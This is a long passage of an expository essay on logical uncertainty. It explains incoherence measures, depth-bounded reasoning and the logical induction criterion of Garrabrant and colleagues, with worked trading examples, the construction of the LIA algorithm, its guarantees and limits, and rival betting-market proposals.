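Suppose a reasoner knows that a program returns 0, 1 or 2, and has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in these outcomes. The credences add up to 1.2, and their incoherence is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. The reasoner can calculate a credence that the program returns 0 or 1 in two ways. Adding the first two credences gives 0.8, and subtracting the third from 1 gives 0.6. The two methods would give the same answer if the reasoner were coherent. Here, choosing 0.8 raises the incoherence to 0.10, while choosing 0.6 leaves it unchanged.

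However, the measure still depends on which worlds we count. If we count only worlds where arithmetic holds, a credence of 0.1 that the distant digit is a 7 has an incoherence of 0.9 if the digit is a 7 and 0.1 if it is not. This is the absolute error, which, as we saw earlier, rewards false certainty. Even if the measure is meant for comparing reasoners, not for choosing credences, nobody can use it to compare reasoners on this question without computing the digit.

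### Are the limits arbitrary?

The number of steps in a proof depends on the available rules. Logicians often use the resolution rule, which derives q from "p or q" and "not p or q". If we add it to the basic rules, the inference that needed a case distinction takes one step at depth 0. We could even add a rule that goes directly from the Peano axioms to a difficult theorem, and every reasoner who can perform one step could then become as confident of the theorem as of the axioms.

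Skipper and Bjerring deliberately leave the set of rules open. They don't claim to describe how people reason, and they say that time or brain activity could replace the number of steps as a measure of effort. They need only some way to represent that certain inferences are harder than others. This is a fair defense of their framework, but it means that we can't determine from the framework alone whether a particular person's credences are reasonable.

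Depth-bounded logic gives a better answer, at least about where the first level ends. Its basic rules use only information the reasoner has, while deeper inferences require supposing something the reasoner doesn't know. A defender can say that resolution belongs at depth 1, because the natural way to justify it is to suppose p and then suppose not p.

The choice between depth 2 and depth 3 is harder to defend on these grounds. Depth also depends on which questions the reasoner may ask. A reasoner who can ask only "Is it a 0?", "Is it a 1?" and so on may need nine nested distinctions to tell apart the ten possible values of a digit. Four are enough if the reasoner can ask questions such as "Is it less than 5?"

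For a computer program, the limit need not be arbitrary, because its code determines its rules and its user determines how long it runs. A person could set the limit by weighing gains against effort, as Pettigrew does, and reasoning one level deeper whenever the expected gain is worth it. The limit would then vary with the stakes, and a depth adequate for a $1 bet might be negligent for designing a bridge.

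### Does anything favor 1/10?

None of the standards that limit coherence to proofs requires a person to know the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody has proved what it is, and the calculation would take far more steps than any realistic value of n.

In depth-bounded logic, depth measures the difficulty that comes from case distinctions but ignores length. A calculation whose inputs are all known involves no case distinctions, since each line follows from earlier ones. If someone wrote out the whole calculation in propositional logic, the digit would therefore follow at depth 0, and the reasoner is excused only because the formula would have more than 10^100 parts. The equivalence of F and G requires depth 1, even though its proof takes only a few lines.

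Before the calculation, the reasoner knows only that exactly one of ten claims about the digit is true. In the system of Baldi and colleagues, all the weight starts on this one piece of information, so the claim that the digit is a 7 has belief 0 and plausibility 1. To reach a credence of 1/10, the reasoner has to consider the ten cases and weight them equally. The logic doesn't require equal weights, and Baldi and colleagues say that such weights come from "extra-logical reasons". Skipper and Bjerring also let the reasoner weight the worlds in any way, and Good's rule permits a coherent set of ten credences that gives 0.91 to a 7.

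A defender of bounds from 0 to 1 can say that they represent ignorance more accurately than a credence of 1/10 does, since a reasoner who knows nothing about the digit has no more reason to weight the possibilities equally than unequally. But bounds this wide don't help someone who has to set a price for a bet on the digit.

Another defense is that coherence was never supposed to provide starting credences. The ordinary probability axioms don't determine what credence to have that a bent coin will land heads either, and we don't reject them for that. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a single standard to settle every question about credences, but we still need some other principle to choose them.

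*MIRI's New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates the task of respecting logical relationships between claims from the task of learning from frequencies. In the second task, if 90% of similar claims have been true and the reasoner can't work out this one, the base rate is 90%. A credence of 1/10 that the 10^100th digit is a 7 also comes from the second task. To justify it, the reasoner has to count how often 7s occur among the digits it can compute, and decide whether the 10^100th digit is similar enough to them for the count to apply.

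## What makes prices for mathematical claims unexploitable?

Prices for mathematical claims are unexploitable if no trader that computes quickly can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a standard for credences, the logical induction criterion. They treat a credence in a sentence as the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Standards based on proofs leave the starting credences open, but the logical induction criterion constrains them indirectly, because a trader can exploit prices that keep missing a pattern that a fast program can find.

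The sentences can be about anything a formal language can express, including what a program will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of an AI agent that meets an unfamiliar program and must decide how confident to be about its behavior before any proof is available.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day. Writing the credences down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1 is even, but they have to count if the sum has sixteen ones.

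A deductive process is a program that reveals proved sentences day by day. Dₙ is the set of sentences it has revealed by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A world, which is an assignment of truth values, is still open on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and handles "and", "or", "not" and "if" correctly. A world treats equations, and sentences that begin with "for every" or "there is", as single units, so some open world makes "7 × 8 = 54" true until the deductive process has produced enough facts about multiplication to rule this out.

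Open worlds are much like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, but with a definite rule for when reasoning eliminates one. An open world is ruled out when the deductive process reveals a sentence that is false in it. All tautologies are true in the open worlds from the first day, although the reasoner may price them well below $1.

### Traders and exploitation

A trading strategy for day n lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy of each. A negative number means selling. The formulas may combine any prices up to and including day n by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can never divide by zero. For example, a strategy might buy max(0, 0.5 − Pₙ(φ)) shares of φ, which means buying more the further the price falls below 50 cents and none at 50 cents or above.

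Every trade takes place at the day's prices. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the trade costs $2.47. The reasoner's credences also value the trader's net holdings at $2.47, so the trader profits only if those credences undervalue the holdings.

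A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. Traders can therefore use more computing time on later days. The choice of polynomial time is partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as a constant times n² steps, would give less capable reasoners that run faster.

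To value a trader's holdings on day n, choose a world W that is still open, count each share as $1 if its sentence is true in W and as $0 if not, and include all the cash spent and received. Write W(T₁ + ... + Tₙ) for the result. The trader exploits the market if the set of all such values,

{ W(T₁ + ... + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is any world open on day n },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor.

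Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. On day 9, the trader's holdings are worth −$4.50 in the open worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10, the deductive process reveals the sentence, which rules out those worlds. The holdings are then worth $5, and their value grows to $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. The value never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market.

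The lower bound excludes traders who succeed only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of an undecided sentence and later sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It makes money on every round, but the shares it holds before each sale might be worthless. Its possible losses therefore have no limit, so it does not exploit the market.

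Other fields also test whether a bettor can make unlimited gains from limited risk. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), a sceptic must bet against a forecaster without ever risking debt, and the forecaster wins if the sceptic's capital stays bounded. Mathematicians also use such bets to define randomness. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes a theorem that a sequence of bits is "computably random" exactly when no computable trader with limited credit can make unlimited gains by betting on it.

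### A sentence and its double negation

One of the simplest traders compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ". It buys the cheaper one and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, and the number of shares equals the difference in price. Its strategy for day n is

[Pₙ(not not φ) − Pₙ(φ)] shares of φ, and [Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(not not φ)] shares of "not not φ".

Suppose φ costs $0.40 and "not not φ" costs $0.55. The trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for $0.06 and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ" for $0.0825, which leaves it with $0.0225. The two sentences have the same truth value in every open world, so whatever the trader owes on one it receives on the other. It is therefore certain to keep the $0.0225, and it doesn't need to know whether φ is true.

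If the prices never change, the trader has gained $2.25 after 100 days and $22.50 after 1,000. Its wealth is never negative in any open world and grows without limit, so the market violates the criterion.

The market could violate the criterion even if the gap between the prices shrinks. If the gap is 1/n on day n, the trader gains 1/n² dollars that day, and its total gain never reaches $1.65. But another trader who makes each trade n times as large gains 1/n dollars on day n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. So the gap has to close faster than 1/n.

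The criterion sets no date by which the gap must close. If the gap stays at 0.15 for a million days and then disappears, the first trader makes $22,500, which is finite. The criterion only concerns totals over all time, so no single day's price can violate it.

### Unprovable sentences

Suppose Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes φ, and the price of φ stays at 0.40. Proofs then never rule out the worlds where φ is true or the worlds where it is false. After n days, a trader that buys one share every day has gained 0.60n dollars in the first kind of world and lost 0.40n dollars in the second, so its possible losses have no limit. A trader that sells one share every day also faces unlimited losses, in the worlds where φ is true. The price can therefore stay at 0.40 forever. It could not converge to 0, because a trader could then buy an unlimited number of shares for less than $1 in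 total.

Unprovable sentences can still have conflicting prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every open world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is sure to gain at least $5, although neither sentence will ever be proved. If it could keep buying at these prices, it would exploit the market.

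### Why strategies must vary continuously with prices

The number of shares a strategy trades must not jump when a price changes slightly. Otherwise, a strategy could buy one share of φ whenever the price is below 0.50 and sell one share whenever it isn't. It would gain 51 cents at a price of 0.49 if φ is true, and 50 cents at a price of 0.50 if φ is false. At any price, the strategy has a chance to win at least 50 cents. If φ is a claim about its own price, the strategy could even win every day.

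A continuous version of the strategy buys one share at prices below 0.49, sells one share at prices above 0.51, and in between buys 100 × (0.50 − price) shares, where a negative amount means selling. At exactly 0.50 it makes no trade, so it can't exploit that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction to continuous strategies as giving traders only finite precision when they read prices. This limits traders little, since they can make the transition from buying to selling steeper each day.

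### Building the market

Svozil proves that for any program that trades a single asset, there is a computable series of prices on which the program never makes a profit. To generate these prices, one runs the program, lowers the price whenever it has bought, and raises the price whenever it has sold. In Svozil's example, a trader buys one share at 100 and the price falls to 90. The trader then bets on a fall, the price rises to 99, and the total loss is 19. Conversely, if a program generates prices that change at every step, a trader that can run this program first can profit at every step. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this second result by giving the market more computing time than any trader it has to withstand.

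The logical induction algorithm (LIA) relies on a method for finding prices that are safe against a single trading strategy. It combines all efficiently computable traders into one trader and uses this method to set prices against it.

**Finding prices for one strategy.** Suppose today's strategy involves k sentences. Start with any prices for them, and adjust each price by adding the number of shares the strategy would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell. If the result is above 1 or below 0, replace it with 1 or 0. As a formula,

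new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)).

If this adjustment leaves every price unchanged, then for each sentence the strategy either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0. None of these can make money, because a share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0.

Such prices always exist because, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The k prices are the coordinates of a point in a k-dimensional cube. The adjustment is continuous because the strategy is, which is why Garrabrant and colleagues require continuous strategies.

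The theorem guarantees that the prices exist but doesn't show how to find them. Repeating the adjustment may not work. With the double-negation trader, prices of 0.40 and 0.55 become 0.55 and 0.40, then 0.40 and 0.55 again, and so on forever. They never reach the fixed prices, where both sentences have the same price. Fixed prices may also be irrational numbers, which a program can't write out in full.

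The program therefore looks for prices at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Since the strategy is continuous, prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition. Some of these prices are fractions, so the program will eventually find a suitable list by testing every possible list of fractions in turn. Each test takes finitely many steps because the k sentences have at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values. On day 10, for example, the permitted gain is 1/1,024 of a dollar, so any two prices within 1/32 of each other would keep the double-negation trader's gain within the limit.

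If the program does this every day against the same trader, the trader's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1 in every world, so the trader cannot exploit the market.

This step resembles earlier work on forecasting. *Defensive forecasting* proves that if a bettor announces a continuous strategy before each forecast, the forecaster can keep the bettor's capital from ever growing. For a single yes-or-no event, the proof doesn't need Brouwer's theorem. If the bettor would bet on "yes" at every probability, the forecaster announces 1, and if the bettor would always bet on "no", the forecaster announces 0. Otherwise, by continuity, the bettor stakes nothing at some probability, and the forecaster announces that probability. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Akimichi Takemura first obtained a more general version in 2004.

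**Capping losses.** The program has to limit each trader's losses before combining the traders, because one trader's unlimited losses could otherwise offset another's unlimited gains. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars and shrinks any trade that could take the trader's losses beyond b in some open world. For example, if a trader with a $5 budget has holdings worth −$3 in one open world, and today's trade could lose another $4 there, the program halves the trade to keep the loss within the remaining $2. Shrinking trades instead of cancelling them keeps the strategy continuous. A trader has to stop trading if its possible losses reach the full budget, and is unaffected if they always stay below b.

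To combine the traders, the algorithm next lists all the efficiently computable ones. No general method can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and lets each program run only for the time its polynomial allows. If a program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day.

The right budget for each trader is also unknown, so the program includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds the scaled trades together. The sum is a single trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm.

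The program can calculate this infinite sum in finitely many steps. The kth trader starts only on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. For each one, the program can calculate a limit on how much that trader could have lost so far. Budgets above that limit have no effect, so the program can treat all copies of the trader with larger budgets as one.

The firm can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If an efficiently computable trader exploits the market, its possible losses are limited, so some copy of it has a large enough budget to trade freely. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on everything else, so it exploits the market too.

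On each day n, the firm writes its strategy using the earlier prices, with that day's prices left as unknowns in its formulas. The program searches for prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all time, the firm gains less than $1 in any world, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader. Every step is a finite computation, so a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

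The proof also limits how much each trader can make. If the tenth trader on the list has a budget of $5, the firm scales its trades by 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768. Since the firm gains less than $1 in total and loses at most $2 on the other traders, this trader can make at most 3 × 32,768 dollars, or $98,304. The limit is far higher for traders further down the list, and it depends on the list's order, which is arbitrary. The criterion requires only that each trader has some limit.

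### What changes from de Finetti's Dutch book

The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of de Finetti's requirement that a reasoner avoid Dutch books. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, repeat Eells's observation that de Finetti's bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't in order to exploit the reasoner. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can be safe from every such bookmaker. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker requirement.

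| | De Finetti | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets against the reasoner | Any bookmaker, however hard the bets are to find | A program that writes its trades in polynomial time |
| Worlds used to value the bets | All logically possible worlds | Worlds still open on the day |
| What the reasoner must avoid | A single sure loss | Unlimited losses to a trader with limited risk |

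The main change is to limit the bookmaker's computing power, but this would not be enough if a single sure loss still counted as a failure. For any logical fact, there is a fast program with that fact written into it, and no time limit excludes it. If the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, for example, then some very simple trader always buys shares in that claim, even though nobody can tell which trader has the right digit. If it buys at 10 cents, it gains 90 cents a share once the deductive process reveals the digit.

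The criterion allows such a trader as long as its total profit is finite. If the market corrects each price once a proof appears, a trader can make unlimited profits only by finding infinitely many mispriced sentences. Its program can't store infinitely many facts, so it needs a rule for finding these sentences, and its limited computing power restricts which rules it can use. The criterion therefore barely constrains the price for the 10^100th digit alone, but it can constrain the prices for a long series of digits.

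Under relative coherence, the bookmaker can use only what the reasoner has already proved. Traders betting against a logical inductor, however, can bet on a pattern that nobody has proved, and the inductor's prices have to reflect that pattern if betting on it would keep making money.

### Claims that can be neither verified nor falsified

In a logical inductor's market, a proof settles a bet. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market that doesn't depend on proofs. "Bob will die" is verifiable, because if it is true, we will eventually find out, and "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, because if it is false, we will eventually find out. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is neither, because however many pairs we find, they might be the last, and however long we search without finding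 another, there might be one further on.

They make three complaints about logical induction:

- It ignores the structure of "for every" and "there is", so it reveals nothing about how the price of "there is an x with property F" relates to prices for particular numbers.
- It depends on a formal theory but doesn't explain why anyone should trust that theory.
- It is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

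The first complaint is overstated. A deductive process for Peano arithmetic reveals that "5 has property F" implies "some number has property F", so the second sentence's price must end up at least as high as the first's. Logical inductors do fail the Gaifman condition, but no computable reasoner that is coherent in the limit can satisfy it for arithmetic. The second complaint is more serious, because the criterion takes the deductive process as given. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would prefer to trust formal theories because trading on them makes money. They suggest measuring a theory's strength by the most wealth an agent could acquire by trading only in accordance with it.

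Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable series of payments approaches $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one. For example, suppose we settle bets without proofs by checking a claim on day t for only the numbers up to t. We would then pay $1 every day for the false sentence "there is a number x that is at least as large as every number y", because t is at least as large as every number up to t. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's proof uses sentences with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", but two layers are enough by a standard result in computability theory.

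Their market instead settles bets with a game adapted from one by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A Verifier tries to show that a sentence is true, and a Falsifier tries to show it is false. If the sentence begins with "there is", the Verifier chooses a finite set of numbers to try. If it begins with "for every", the Falsifier chooses a finite set of numbers to test. They continue until they reach a claim anyone can check by calculation, and the Verifier wins $1 if that claim is true. The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as its Verifier.

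For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier names some numbers, and the Verifier has to find a pair of twin primes above each of them. If the conjecture is true, a program that searches upward from each number will always find one.

In this market, each trader's demand for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never increases as the price rises. This makes it easy to find, without a fixed-point theorem, a price at which traders demand equal numbers of shares in the sentence and its negation. At that price, the traders' gains on one side cancel their losses on the other, so the traders as a group cannot gain, and no single trader can exploit the market. But because demand can depend on only one price, a trader comparing a sentence with its double negation has to predict one of the two prices.

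Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if some program can always win as its Verifier, and $0 if some program can always win as its Falsifier. The price of the twin prime conjecture would then approach $1 if the conjecture is true, even if Peano arithmetic can't prove it. In a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of a true but unprovable sentence settles below $1.

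This conclusion seems too strong. Sentences of the form "there is an x such that for every y..." have two layers. If such a sentence is true, a program can win as Verifier by naming a suitable x. If it is false, a program can win as Falsifier by searching for a counterexample to each x the Verifier names. Prices set by a program would therefore approach the truth about all these sentences, which the result about two layers rules out.

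The proof appears to assume that the losing player eventually moves. The rules let a player pass while working out a move, and they set no deadline. A Falsifier without a good reply could pass forever, and the Verifier would never collect the $1. A deadline would prevent this, but then a Verifier that needed a long search to find the next pair of twin primes could lose a game it would otherwise have won.

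## What do unexploitable prices guarantee, and how soon?

Prices that no fast trader can exploit become coherent in the long run. They also come to reflect any pattern that a fast program can find, often long before proofs confirm it. But the logical induction criterion doesn't limit how long this takes, so it places no constraint on the prices for any particular day.

### Prices settle down

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges to a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader who buys low and sells high. Suppose the price of some sentence falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. The trader buys one share when the price is below 40 cents, sells it once the price is above 60, and repeats, earning at least 20 cents each round. It never owns more than one share, so it never risks more than 40 cents, while its gains grow without limit.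 The trader therefore exploits the market without needing to know what the sentence means.

In the full proof, the trader makes this strategy continuous by buying and selling gradually as the price moves, always owning between zero and one share.

The limits obey the probability axioms. Suppose a theory proves that A and B can't both be true, but the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". Once the deductive process has revealed this proof, a trader can sell one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "A or B" for 60. The share it buys pays exactly what it owes on the two it sold, so it gains 10 cents a day forever.

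Getting the right answers in the limit is easy. A program could price every sentence at $0 and raise the price to $1 when it finds a proof, and every theorem would eventually cost $1. Logical inductors are interesting because they can price theorems correctly before they are proved.

### Beliefs that run ahead of proofs

Suppose a program can write out a sequence of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth sentence on day n, then approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. They call this provability induction.

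For example, suppose a program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the claim that it returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each φₙ can be proved by running the program on n, but the run might take so long that the deductive process reveals φₙ only on day 10ⁿ. A logical inductor will still give φₙ a price close to $1 by day n, for all large enough n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next one.

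The trader behind this theorem waits until some φₙ costs less than 90 cents on day n, buys one share, waits for the proof to appear, and then repeats the process. Each purchase earns more than 10 cents, and the trader never holds more than one unproved share. If φₙ costs less than 90 cents on day n for infinitely many n, the trader's gains are unlimited. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

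Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice. The sequence φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, φ₁₆ and so on is also efficiently computable, so the price of the n²th sentence on day n approaches $1 too.

A similar theorem covers relationships between sentences. For the program above, exactly one of "it returns 0 on input n", "it returns 1" and "it returns 2" is true. Even if nobody can tell which, the sum of the three prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Coherence in the limit doesn't guarantee this on its own.

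### Frequencies and calibration

Some sequences have no pattern that a trader can use. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences, each provable or disprovable, pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subsequence that a permitted rule selects. The rule must run in polynomial time and may depend continuously on the market's prices. If a program can write out such a sequence in polynomial time, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p.

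To see why, suppose a tenth of the sentences are true, but shares in them keep costing 5 cents. The trader from the previous theorem can buy shares whenever they are this cheap, again limiting how many unsettled ones it holds at once. Its purchases are a selection from the sequence, so about a tenth of them pay $1, and it gains about 5 cents a share on average. The definition has to include selection rules that use prices because otherwise the cheap sentences could be the false ones, and the trader would lose money.

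The calibration theorem concerns how often sentences at a given price are true. Suppose an efficiently computable sequence contains only provable or disprovable sentences, and infinitely many of them cost about 80 cents on their own day (day n for the nth sentence). If the fraction of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

If the fraction of true sentences doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps coming back toward the stated price. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences arranged in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own very distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the fraction that are true jumps above 0.9 after a true cluster and falls below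 0.1 after a false one. A reasoner that sets this price therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose "80%" claims have come true too rarely can raise the share that come true by giving 80% to things it is sure of. A stronger theorem rules out this trick. On any set of sentences that a fast program can select, the average error, with overpricing and underpricing offsetting each other, can't settle at anything other than zero. It does approach zero if a fast program can also find out how each selected sentence turned out before the next one comes up.

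### Which digits of π should cost 10 cents?

A logical inductor learns the digits of π themselves, because a program can compute the nth digit in a number of steps polynomial in n. Consider the sequence whose nth sentence is "the nth digit of π is a 7" if that is true and "the nth digit of π is not a 7" if it isn't. A program can write out this sequence in polynomial time, and every sentence in it is provable, so by provability induction the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The abstract of *Logical Induction* is easy to misread on this point. It says that if late digits of π are hard to predict, an inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, but the nth digit is not hard to predict in the relevant sense.

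In the body of the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues use much more distant digits. Their nth claim is about digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3 for n = 4. The claims are short because they can use the expression "Ack(n, n)" instead of the number, but nobody can compute the digits from the fourth claim on.

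| The nth claim is about | Steps to compute the digit | Price of "it is a 7" on day n, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| The nth digit | Polynomial in n | Close to $0 or $1 |
| The 10ⁿth digit | More than 10ⁿ by the standard methods | Close to 10 cents, if the digits are pseudorandom |
| The Ack(n, n)th digit | Far out of reach | Close to 10 cents, if the digits are pseudorandom |

Pseudorandomness is an assumption in both of the last two rows, and a slightly riskier one for the 10ⁿth digits. The market may compute for much longer than any trader can, so its prices could in principle reveal digits that no trader could calculate. This is hard to imagine for the Ackermann digits, which are too distant for any realistic market to calculate.

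The claim that the 10^100th digit is a 7 belongs to two of these sequences. It is number 100 in the second, so an inductor that has learned the pattern by then will price it at about 10 cents on day 100. It is number 10^100 in the first, so by about day 10^100 the price should be close to $0 or $1. These prices don't conflict, because the inductor has had far more time to compute by the later day.

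### Certainty without proof

The limit of a sentence's price is below $1 if the theory doesn't prove the sentence, and above $0 if the theory doesn't refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that for any sentence the theory doesn't refute, the limit is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a fixed positive number and κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This guaranteed minimum is higher for simpler sentences, and ten extra bits lower it by a factor of about 1,000.

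This theorem is about sentences that have no proof at all. A logical inductor can, and often should, become nearly certain of a theorem before anyone proves it. It may even be completely certain of an unprovable sentence for a while, as long as it doesn't stay that way.

The theorem also explains why logical inductors are not Gaifman inductive, and so may never become certain of a true universal claim. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that Peano arithmetic yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the credence that there is no contradiction of any length does not approach 1, and isn't guaranteed even to be high. Similarly, if a program never halts, the inductor's credence on day n that it halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, but the credence that it ever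 halts does not approach 0 if Peano arithmetic can't prove that the program runs forever.

### Nothing is guaranteed by any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on finitely many days. In their example, every price is set to 0 on day 23, but the same holds if every price is set to 0 for the first trillion days. So we can never tell from finitely many days of prices that a program violates the criterion. The criterion also gives no guidance to someone who has to bet on the 10^100th digit of π this afternoon.

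Particular algorithms can do better than the criterion requires. LIA, for example, caps each trader's total gains. Suppose the patient trader who buys theorems for less than 90 cents is tenth on LIA's list. It never risks as much as $1, so its cap is 3 × 2¹¹ dollars, or $6,144. It gains more than 10 cents on each purchase, so the cap allows about 61,000 mistakes. But the trader has to wait for a proof between purchases, and if each proof takes ten times as long to appear as the one before, it would need about 10^1000 days to profit from even a thousand mistakes. LIA's true record may be much better, since a better trader would not wait so long, but this argument doesn't establish that.

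No logical inductor can come with a computable schedule for learning theorems. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε and return a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price always stays above 1 − ε. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day after the promised one on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

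If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ is not a theorem, its price has a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always finish, giving us a general method for deciding whether a sentence is a theorem, which is impossible.

LIA is also extremely slow. It finds each day's prices by trying lists of fractions one at a time until one works. If the day's trades involve 20 sentences and the program tries only whole numbers of cents, there are about 10^40 possible lists, and it may have to check each against a million combinations of truth values. The exact running time depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify.

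They write that LIA doesn't use its resources efficiently, doesn't decide what to think about, and has its good properties only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear. They call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no program can carry out but which shares with many practical methods the basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones.

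### Is the criterion too strong?

The criterion arguably also demands too much. It requires prices to withstand every efficiently computable trader, so LIA eventually has to run all of them. It can't skip even a trader very late on the list, because a tiny share of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. A logical inductor therefore has to learn every efficiently computable sequence of facts, including ones most people would regard as noise, like the digits of π. A sensible person would notice that the digits look random, give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, and spend their time on other questions.

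LIA can't drop all the traders that will never make money, because no program can always tell which ones they are. Svozil proves this for a simple market in which an asset's price rises by one unit every period. A trader might wait for some unrelated computation to halt before it buys anything, so deciding whether it will ever make a profit requires deciding whether that computation halts. Such a trader needs only a short simulation each day, so LIA's list includes many like it.

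Svozil's main result is that every trading program fails to profit in some computable market. This doesn't offer a shortcut either, because each of those markets is built to defeat one trader. As Svozil points out, a program that always buys and a program that always sells can't both lose on the same price change. A logical inductor can withstand all fast traders at once only because it has to keep their gains finite, not make them lose.

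One way to weaken the criterion would be to count only traders with short programs and have LIA list the simplest first. A fixed limit on length would leave only finitely many traders, so the market would take much less computation to run. But this wouldn't resolve the complaint about π, because a very short program can compute the digits of π. A tighter limit on running time looks more promising. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, say that, to their knowledge, nobody knows whether it is possible to beat chance at guessing the nth digit in fewer than about n steps. If it isn't, traders with less time than that couldn't predict the digits better than chance.

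I also don't find the example of π as damaging as it first appears. By day n, the inductor has had plenty of time to compute the nth digit, so it isn't absurd to expect it to price that digit correctly. But it has to do this for every such sequence, whether or not anyone cares about it. Neither change would help with the missing deadlines, since a market that only has to keep simple traders' gains finite can still have any prices for the first trillion days.

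### Agents that have to choose

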